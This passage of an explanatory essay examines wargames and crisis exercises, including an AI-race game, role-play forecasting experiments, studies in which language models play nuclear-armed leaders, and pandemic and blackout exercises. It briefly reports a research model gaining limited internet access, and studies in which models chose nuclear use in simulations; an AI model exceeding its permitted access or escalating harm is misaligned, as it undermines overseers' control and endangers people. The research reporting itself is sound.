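A game can achieve that aim without being accurate. TIME points out that the belief that very powerful AI is near and probably dangerous is "baked into the game's rules". The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to impress players, though they later found that real progress was closer to the game's pace than they had expected.

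Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build similar games so that researchers can compare the results. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that US officials began a similar exercise in 2022, playing possible American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, so researchers can't yet compare its results with the game's.

### The race in 2025 and 2026

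Events in 2025 looked much like the game. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best and said it cost far less. OpenAI's chief lobbyist cited the narrowing American lead as a reason to cut regulation. The AI policy the White House published in July emphasized speed and did not mention the risk of losing control of superhuman AI, according to TIME. Gruetzemacher had told Axios in March that changes of power in the United States strongly affected races in the game.

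In the games, companies had generally been less responsible than either government, but in September 2026 some of the roles seemed to reverse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, as quoted in CP24's *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. President Trump was meanwhile pressing for American dominance in AI, according to Independent Australia's commentary *Trump accelerates AI race as industry leaders urge caution*.

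The reversal may be smaller than it looks. Companies in the game also spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, and then cut corners themselves. Real companies' actions are better evidence than what their leaders publish. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This shows that a company will sometimes stop for at least 11 days after a security failure without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would give up its lead for a year.

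The best support for the game's explanation of racing comes from the companies' own staff. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for action. Their July statement, quoted in Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is the position of company A in the table. The workers are not entirely independent witnesses, since arguments about AI races have circulated in these companies for years, and four of the 43 games were for AI companies. But they know more about the pressure than a student playing a chief executive.

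### The lawsuit the game left out

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani, they allege that the leaders' public statements on 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

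The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company deciding by itself to slow down. In the table, they accept that company A may slow down alone and risk getting 0, but they want to forbid the agreement that would give both companies 4. Their argument has some force, because companies could use an agreement to slow down for safety to avoid competing. An outsider would have trouble telling whether the companies were acting for safety or to avoid competition, for much the same reason that the companies have trouble checking on each other.

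The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and written that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI companies. Such a law could provide the inspections that the two companies in the example needed, without a private deal between competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption from competition law but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

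Nothing in the published patterns suggests that players had to deal with this problem. The rules allow for lawsuits when a government tries to take over a company, but the study mentions no customer or competition authority challenging an agreement between companies. A facilitator could have invented such a challenge, but the teams had no reason to raise the issue.

Intelligence Rising is therefore most useful for teaching. It can help a minister or executive understand why a sincere promise to slow down may not be enough, and why teams have to arrange verification before the final turns. It can't show how likely a race or a war is. It is also a poor guide to energy crises, because it has no score for electricity. If a team loses access to chips, the facilitator decides how much this slows its research. The designers of the CSIS blockade games, by contrast, counted ships and fuel.

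The designers could test how much of the racing comes from the wish to win. In half of the games, they could let all the teams win together if they reached the last turn without deploying unsafe AI, and keep the other rules the same. If the teams still raced, fear of their rivals would be a more likely cause than the wish to win.

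## Experiments on whether role-play and AI players predict real decisions

Nobody can yet compare the results of Intelligence Rising with the outcome of a real AI race, because the race is still going on. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, and Kesten Green avoided this problem by using disputes that had already ended. They disguised the details, had people act out the disputes and compared the role-players' decisions with those of the real parties. AI players have since made it easy to run a game hundreds of times, but researchers have rarely compared the results with what people do.

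### Eight disputes acted out by students

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes role-plays of a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Each group had two players for each side and a mediator. They read their roles, put on name badges, read an account of the dispute and negotiated for about an hour. If the two sides hadn't settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. The players then picked the option on a list that matched their decision. Of the 22 groups, 18 picked what the real parties had agreed.

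Most of the players were students. Two groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group settled within 90 minutes, but both picked the real agreement when Green asked how their talks would have ended.

For comparison, other students read about the disputes and predicted the outcomes using only their own judgment. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, also made predictions. Green emailed 558 people, mostly game theorists, and 21 returned completed questionnaires. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes and combined the results. The table shows how often each method picked the real outcome, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Each role-play group counts as one forecast.

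| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17% | 5% (60) | 6% (17) | 29% (14) |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25% | 13% (38) | 29% (17) | 60% (10) |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% (68) | 23% (13) | 75% (12) |
| One US telecoms company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% (34) | 0% (7) | 40% (10) |
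| Steel company managers disagree about new plants | 33% | 35% (43) | 22% (18) | 59% (17) |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25% | 35% (31) | 43% (7) | 60% (10) |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% (35) | 75% (8) | 90% (10) |
| Nurses and managers argue over pay | 33% | 64% (45) | 50% (14) | 82% (22) |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31% (354)** | **31% (101)** | **62% (105)** |

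Role-players were right twice as often as the game theorists, who did no better than students who had only read about the disputes. The most common role-play decision matched the real one in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands.

Few people expect this result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, including academics, business school alumni and police educators, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more experience.

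The less common outcomes of a role-play can also be useful. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Most role-plays ended in agreement, but in 42% the parties canceled the contract, as they did in reality. People who only read about the case put the chance of cancellation at 12%. The most common role-play result was the wrong prediction, but the 42% was a good reason to prepare for a cancellation.

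### Acting and imagining

*Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) used nine disputes to test the advice, often given to negotiators, to put themselves in the other side's shoes. Naval postgraduate students who thought through each party's position predicted the decisions correctly 31% of the time, and second-year university students did so 33% of the time. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

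The benefit therefore seems to come from the interaction. Someone imagining a negotiation has to invent both the union's demand and the managers' answer, while a role-player responds to a demand somebody else has made. So officials in a tabletop exercise may learn more if somebody plays the fuel distributor and can refuse them than if they only discuss what the distributor would probably do.

Structured analogies, a cheaper method, fall between the two in accuracy. Forecasters who listed similar past conflicts and checked how they ended were right 45% of the time, according to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*.

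One case that Armstrong left out supports the same explanation. It concerned a drug company's board in conflict with its customers, but nobody played the customers. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-players. Armstrong excluded the case because the two sides didn't interact, which is a sensible reason, but he gave it after seeing the results. With the case included, the role-players were still right more often in Green's original comparison, by 64% to 37%.

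### How much weight the results can bear

Eight disputes are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random. In the first three in the table, which Armstrong had prepared, students who used their own judgment were right only 11% of the time, far less than the 25% they would have scored by guessing. This suggests that the outcomes were unusually surprising, which makes any better method look good. In Green's five disputes, the students were right 43% of the time and the role-players 66%. That lead of 23 percentage points is about half of role-play's lead in Armstrong's cases. Armstrong considered this kind of bias and found that role-play removed about half of the errors in both easy and hard cases.

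The answer lists also helped everyone, because Green compiled most of them after the disputes had ended and could make sure that the real outcome was an option. The role-players saw the list before they started, so they knew what kinds of settlement were possible. People in a real crisis have no such list, and the outcome may be one that nobody would have thought to include. Even so, when Green asked five people to rate the options, most raters thought that none fully matched the real outcome in three of the eight disputes.

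Some participants may have recognized a case. Green asked them whether they had and excluded forecasts from people who correctly identified the real dispute, but he had to rely on their honesty and memory. One student in the steel company case recognized it but didn't remember the decision, and Green kept her group's result.

Game theorists could object that the experiments didn't test game theory, because Green found no evidence that the participating game theorists had built formal models of the disputes. His results show what happens when somebody asks game theorists for a forecast. That is useful to a manager, but it doesn't settle whether game theory itself can predict decisions.

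The most serious weakness is the lack of independent replication. In 2005, Green could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. Armstrong had also handled Green's 2002 paper for the journal that published it. With the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Armstrong disclosed this himself, and Green published his materials so that others could check them. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green said it would be valuable for supporters of game theory to repeat the experiments. Until somebody does, the fairest conclusion is that role-play probably predicts decisions in disputes like these better than unaided judgment does, but by an uncertain margin.

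### From two parties to a cascade

Most of Green's disputes had two sides, one main decision and a briefing that explained what each side wanted. In a cascade, a telecoms company may not know which of its exchanges the grid operator depends on. A player who behaves exactly like the real manager will still make the wrong decision if the briefing is wrong about these dependencies. Role-play can show how people react to a fuel shortage, but the amount of fuel available has to be worked out separately.

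Errors also accumulate. Suppose a crisis depends on five decisions in a row and a single role-play predicts each with 62% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is only 9%. Running many role-plays and using the most common decision would help. If that were right seven times out of eight, the chance would rise to 51%. But if the first prediction is wrong, the players may spend the rest of the exercise on decisions that never arise in reality.

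Some steps in a cascading crisis involve no negotiation, such as the automatic disconnection of data centers in Virginia in 2024. Engineering data on the equipment would predict such a disconnection better than role-play would.

One piece of evidence suggests that role-play can work with more parties. In 1999, New Zealand's government split its electricity generator into three companies that would compete with each other and with Contact Energy, a company it had created earlier. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because the players' behavior was so different from what they expected of the new market. A Contact manager told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future" and that ignoring it had cost the company. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's recollection, and companies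 have less reason to remember simulations that they were right to ignore.

### How much four runs can show

Organizers often stress that every group did the same thing, as when all four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted to counterattack. Even when all four agree, four groups are weak evidence of how often other groups would want to counterattack.

If four independent groups all counterattack, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all possible groups that would do so runs from about 40% to 100%. The interval excludes a lower rate only if that rate would produce four counterattacks out of four less than 2.5% of the time. At a rate of 40%, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 2.6%, so 40% is just inside the interval. By the same calculation, up to 60% of all groups could show a behavior that none of the four did.

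More runs narrow the range slowly. The lower limit rises to 69% if 10 out of 10 groups counterattack, 83% if 20 out of 20 do, and 90% if about 35 out of 35 do. Even if Green's disputes were a random sample, his seven correct results out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs of the same exercise usually share a scenario and often a facilitator. In an extreme hypothetical case, half of all facilitators describe the crisis in a way that makes every group counterattack, and the other half in a way that makes none do so. The overall rate of counterattack is 50%. Four independent groups with different facilitators would all counterattack about 6% of the time, but four groups with the same facilitator would all do so half the time, because the last three runs would always repeat the first result and add no information.

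A shared scenario has a similar effect because any mistake in it carries over to every run, as in the CSIS blockade games. Organizers who can afford four runs and want a general finding would do better to vary the facilitator and some scenario details than to repeat everything exactly.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that most of the wargames they have reviewed that were presented as analytic did not adequately measure statistical significance or run enough comparison games. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They acknowledge that human games are expensive and hard to control, but point out that AI players can complete hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens.

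### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament between three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice at random with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

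In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options involving concessions or surrender, even when losing. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting position, which they chose 6.9% of the time.

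Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and the program's accident rule raised that choice to the top of the scale.

GPT-5.2 also behaved differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used them every time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

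The experiment was small, even though AI games are cheap to run. It had 21 games for 42 possible combinations of seven scenarios and six model pairings (including each model against itself), so most combinations were played once or not at all.

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. They put each question to each model five times and shuffled the answer options. In scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, so one run is a poor guide even to what the same model would do next.

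The share of these models' answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%. These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's much higher figures, because Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. The figure for a long game can be far higher than the rate per decision. If turns were independent, a player with a 15% chance of making a nuclear move on each turn would make at least one in about 93% of 16-turn games.

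### Three explanations for the escalation

League and Dawson expected similar escalation when they set up their own game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the AI players set their own goals, and they avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, but the players still found ways out of the crisis. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began to use nuclear weapons.

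League and Dawson suggest that the goal caused the escalation, but they don't claim to have shown it, because they ran each version only a few times. If they ran each version three times, for example, three peaceful games would be compatible with a true escalation rate as high as 71%, and three nuclear games with a rate as low as 29%.

Other researchers have different explanations. According to League and Dawson, Payne thinks the cause is in the models themselves. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts the models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if an enemy believes it. Officials may express doubts in private meetings, but few of those discussions reach a model's training data.

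The explanations are compatible. A model may have learned mostly about threats but use that material only when it is instructed to win. Payne's game always produced a winner, by knockout or on the final balance, so it may have encouraged the same behavior as Red's new goal.

League and Dawson propose to separate two of the possible causes of escalation with a few hundred games that use one model and one scenario. Some players would receive a goal and others would set their own. Some would choose moves from a menu, as in Payne's tournament, and others would describe any move they liked. If the players who received a goal escalated and the rest didn't, whether or not they had a menu, the goal would be the likely cause. If only the players with a menu escalated, listing nuclear options might be prompting players to choose them.

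Seemingly unimportant changes can also affect the results. In Jensen's study, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

### An AI Russia against NATO officers

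In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had a version of ChatGPT play Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise as a test of the AI, not the officers. The simulated crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

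When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged video of the boarding. It also began undersea operations that Russia could deny. The response split the NATO players. Some wanted to continue, while others feared losing the argument in public.

The attachés and outside experts on Russia found this behavior coherent and in many ways familiar. They mainly criticized the AI for being too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, and it did not show Vladimir Putin's personal style. Some also noticed that it kept increasing the pressure whatever NATO did, as if following a script.

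This is almost the opposite of what happened in Payne's tournament, and the instructions probably explain much of the difference. The organizers gave the AI a scoring system that penalized escalation. Wolfe also suggests that such models tend to produce rational, consensus-style answers. That tendency is a weak explanation by itself, given the nuclear strikes in Payne's games, although those games used different models.

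The officers' approval is evidence that an AI opponent can make a game challenging, but not that it can predict what Russia would do. No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so nobody knows whether experts would have found a human team more convincing. A move may also seem plausible even though the real government would never make it.

### Students and models in the same crises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of six AI models with those of MBA students who had played four simulations at US universities. Three simulations concerned international tensions in the Arctic, the Middle East and around Taiwan. The fourth was a wildfire in the United States, with roles for a power utility, emergency agencies and technology companies. Each group of students played one organization or country and chose one economic, one security and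 one political action per round. The models received the same material and options.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That is about what random choice would produce, since each decision had three to six options and guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models start out similar to people and diverge as a crisis develops. Part of the drop in agreement after the first round is because the wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Its six players made 18 of the 63 decisions in the first round and none of those in the second round.

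Another problem is that only one group of students seems to have played each role. If a second group agreed with the first only half the time, a model that scored 54% would match the first group as well as other students do, but if the two groups agreed 90% of the time, 54% would be poor. Researchers need at least two human groups per role to interpret the score, and preferably some officials, since MBA students may not behave like the people who run a power company or a ministry.

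Jensen and colleagues summarize an earlier study that did compare AI models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Many projects have no human comparison. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a plan for 3,840 games in which AI models bargain over Greenland, and acknowledges that no people had played the same game.

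### What AI players can add

AI players are most useful before people play. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to write injects, prepare answers to questions players might ask, and check a scenario for contradictions. Organizers can also use AI players to find results they have unintentionally built into an exercise.

In the invented fuel shortage from the first section, organizers could have AI players run the crisis 200 times while varying the number of tanker loads and the size of the fuel tanks. If the players kept the AI service running even once with the original figures, the rules must allow it, so a failure by human players would be a real finding. Two hundred failures would prove less, since the models might all have missed the same solution, but the organizers would still have good reason to check whether success was possible.

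Models can also help during play. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a system that can support human players or automate parts of an open-ended wargame. A small city that can't afford a large control cell might use such a system to play an absent telecoms company. But the players' experience would depend on the model's portrayal of the company, so someone from a real telecoms company should check its answers.

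League and Dawson add a reason to study AI players for their own sake. If officials come to rely on AI advice in a crisis, the models' tendencies will affect real decisions. A game between models would then be direct evidence about part of how those decisions are made, if it used the same models and similar instructions.

Predicting what people will do is harder with AI players. Green's method would not work on old disputes, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. League and Dawson saw a related problem in their Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier. A fair test would need to use unresolved disputes and record predictions from models, role-players and experts before the outcomes are known.

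League and Dawson point out that running the same model more times doesn't remove its bias. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* found slightly more agreement among the models alone than among the models and students together, possibly because the models were trained similarly.

Suppose eight models each have a 60% chance of correctly predicting whether a minister will order a blackout, and the two outcomes seem equally likely beforehand. If the models made independent mistakes and all eight gave the same answer, that answer would have a 96% chance of being right. If training on the same texts made them always answer alike, their shared answer would have only a 60% chance of being right.

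## Exercises that were followed by a crisis they resembled

Armstrong and Green could score their role-plays because the disputes behind them had already ended. A few large exercises can instead be checked against a similar crisis that happened months or years after their organizers recorded the scenario and results. Influenza exercises in Britain and the United States came before Covid-19, a European exercise on cyberattacks against energy companies came before the Iberian blackout of 2025, and two American games about oil came before the disruption of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

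Organizers can pick the wrong trigger and still expose the right weakness, so it is better to ask four questions about each exercise than to give a single verdict. Did the organizers choose the right trigger? Did they get the scale right? Did players run into the coordination failures that later occurred? Did anyone act on the findings in time?

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day functional exercise on an influenza pandemic. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organizations. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the World Health Organization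 (WHO) had already declared a pandemic. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

The WHO called Covid-19 a pandemic 51 days after doctors confirmed the first American case. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, described "eerie similarities" between the exercise and the real pandemic.

The trigger only partly matched Covid-19, though. HHS had imagined a new respiratory virus from China, but it was influenza, so the players had tools that nobody had in January 2020. Some existing antiviral drugs worked, and a stockpile of older vaccine could serve as a first dose even though it did not match the new strain. The forecast death toll was within a factor of about two of the more than 1.1 million Covid-19 deaths the United States had recorded by mid-2023. But lockdowns and new vaccines affected that total, so it is a poor check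 on the forecast.

The exercise most closely resembled the real crisis in its coordination problems. Federal plans put HHS in charge of the response, but HHS had no power to give other departments orders and little money to pay them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a disaster fund, but players were unsure whether the law behind it covered a pandemic. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately. It also warned that American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and that imports would not fill the gap because every other country would want them too.

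In the real pandemic, Congress provided its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, more than six weeks after the first confirmed case. A week later the president declared an emergency under the disaster law that had confused the players, and FEMA soon took over coordination from HHS.

Some of these findings could have been made without players. The limits on HHS's authority are in the statutes, and the shortage of mask factories existed regardless of the exercise. HHS was also looking for leadership problems, since it had designed the series to examine what happens when an agency other than FEMA is in charge. The players showed how those problems would appear from day to day. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems, and both sent briefings to the White House, which left people unsure which briefings were official. States did not know which channel to use to request supplies.

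During the exercise, only three of the 12 states reported being unclear about how the government would distribute vaccine and stockpiled supplies, but at the meeting afterwards nearly all of them agreed that this was a problem. Those that had not reported it earlier may have recognized the problem but not had time to write it down, or they may have gone along with others in the room.

Officials had almost no time to act on the report. The head of preparedness at HHS signed its cover memo on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020, the month of the first American case of COVID-19. According to HuffPost, The New York Times found that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. Officials could not have built a mask industry in the five months after the exercise, but they could have quickly decided who would brief the White House.

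### Cygnus and the seventh week

The British government held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19 reached the country. Over 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part, most of them from their usual workplaces. The exercise centered on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

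Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes an influenza pandemic close to the worst case in official plans, with up to half the population infected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. It concludes that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". By the end of 2023, more than 230,000 people in Britain had died with Covid-19, which is within the range in the exercise. The match is partly luck, because the planners had imagined a wave of influenza that nobody managed to stop, while the Covid-19 figure came after years of restrictions and vaccination.

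The players found that local hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead would run out of capacity. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that it could take them. The government's pandemic strategy was spread over at least nine documents, some of which referred to organizations that no longer existed. Many people relied on their memory of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009.

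These gaps were real, and most of them mattered in 2020. Players could find them even with a different virus because they concern what happens when many people are ill at once, whatever the cause. For example, a full hospital needs somewhere to send its patients.

A government's actions in the early weeks depend much more on the virus and on what officials believe they can achieve. The organizers set Cygnus in week seven of the pandemic, when the vaccine had been ordered but was not yet available. By then nobody could trace the contacts of the first patients or stop infected travelers at the airport, so the players dealt with treating the sick and keeping services running. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* points out that they could not test whether they could stop or suppress the virus at the start. Officials had not practiced mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown in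 any exercise in the four UK nations.

The choice of starting point therefore left the main assumption in British planning untested. Officials who expect an influenza pandemic to spread whatever they do will start the exercise after it has spread. The players will then find that the country needs more beds, and the organizers will recommend a better influenza plan. Nothing in such an exercise prompts anyone to ask whether influenza was the right subject. Public Health England did recommend reviewing the 2011 influenza strategy.

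Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak eight months earlier, in February 2016. The scenario for Exercise Alice began with three hospital patients with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The players asked how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak in 2015, and they debated whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. According to the Inquiry, the health department assigned none of the actions to anyone and never finished the paper or the comparison.

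Exercise Alice involved a coronavirus and raised the right questions about quarantine, but it had only 50 patients. In Exercise Cygnus, half the population was infected, but the exercise did not include containment. The Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined the two, which would have meant asking how the country could slow a new coronavirus that was spreading widely.

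### From 22 recommendations to eight

The clearest chance to correct the assumption came in February 2017, when a committee of ministers discussed Cygnus. The ministers agreed that the government should consider encouraging people without essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control the spread of a virus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then left all three out of its work plan.

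The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, and preparations for a possible no-deal Brexit took up staff time. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it seemed to show that the work was being done. The board may therefore have done some harm, since a minister without one might have asked more questions.

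The health department, DHSC, gave a more favorable account of the follow-up, writing that the government had accepted every recommendation and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that only eight of the 22 were complete by June 2020. Both statements can be true, because an action can be taken forward without being completed. Scotland had done better, with all but eight complete when the pandemic began.

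It is harder to say how much the missing work would have helped. Extra capacity in social care would have been useful in any pandemic. Officials had already finished a draft emergency bill and some of the planning for excess deaths. But completing all 22 recommendations would still have left the government without a system for mass testing, because the players in Cygnus had not needed one.

Secrecy made matters worse. Only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body had gone to court, and the association did not learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about the quarantine question would have changed local planning. Outsiders might also have noticed the fixation on influenza, and the Inquiry wants independent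 experts to challenge the design of future exercises.

### Cyber Europe 2024 and a blackout without an attacker

In June 2024, about 5,000 people joined Cyber Europe, a two-day exercise that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, ran from a control center in Athens. Electricity grid operators and gas storage companies had to keep working through a complicated series of simulated cyberattacks. Data center companies, energy regulators and national cyber authorities also took part. Ten months later, Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years.

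The trigger was unlike the one in the exercise. Spain's government ruled out a cyberattack and blamed technical and planning errors, according to the Irish Examiner's *Spain says blackout caused by multiple technical factors and not a cyber*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and they reached a similar conclusion. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a chain of disconnections caused by excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe.

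Grid operators have to keep voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure in the lines, within a narrow range. Power stations help by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment connected to them without doing useful work. If too little is absorbed, the voltage rises. Each power station has protective equipment that disconnects it when the voltage gets too high. A disconnected station no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other stations disconnect too.

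At 12:32:57 on 28 April, Granada lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and in the next second five provinces together lost another 928. By 12:33:21 the power lines to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France had disconnected. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the first loss.

The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output and did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants failed to provide the support the rules required. Operators had other equipment to lower the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the cascade began. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal,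 which left little room for the voltage to rise before protective equipment acted.

The automatic defenses did not help because they relied on load shedding, which is meant for a shortage of power. It is a poor remedy for high voltage because disconnecting customers can raise it further, as Virginia's grid operators had found in 2024 when the data centers disconnected at the same time.

The panel did not assign responsibility, which remains in dispute. *28 de abril, un año después* (2026), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, maintains that official reports clear the company, which has an interest in that reading. The Spanish competition and energy regulator, CNMC (2026), said the system had the regulatory tools to guarantee supply at the time, but recommended better control of sudden voltage changes, regular inspection of protective equipment and closer coordination between network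 operators.

### How the blackout spread

The consequences were much closer to what an energy exercise might cover. Sixty million people lost power for six to 24 hours, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. Trains and metros stopped, traffic lights went dark and airlines canceled most flights. In Portugal, people had great difficulty calling the emergency number from landlines but could still get through wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025).

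The best figures on how the blackout's effects spread come from Spain's central bank. In *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems*, Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) found that card payments from noon onwards totalled about €340 million, 55% less than the €757 million in the same hours of an ordinary Monday three weeks earlier. Payments through Bizum, a service for sending money by phone, dropped by more than 75%.

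The central payment systems mostly kept running on backup power. Payments failed in the shops, where computers, invoicing tools and weighing scales had stopped. Card terminals were rarely the problem, because their batteries last about a day in normal use. Small shops lost more than 80% of their card transactions at the worst moments, while spending at large stores and food retailers fell by only 35% over the rest of the day. Many large stores had generators, and some could approve chip cards without a network connection.

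Communications caused further delays. In many areas, connections returned two hours after the electricity did. Late in the afternoon, the main and backup communications providers for instant transfers had problems at the same time, which shows that a backup supplier is not always independent of the main one. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and even those needed a working network.

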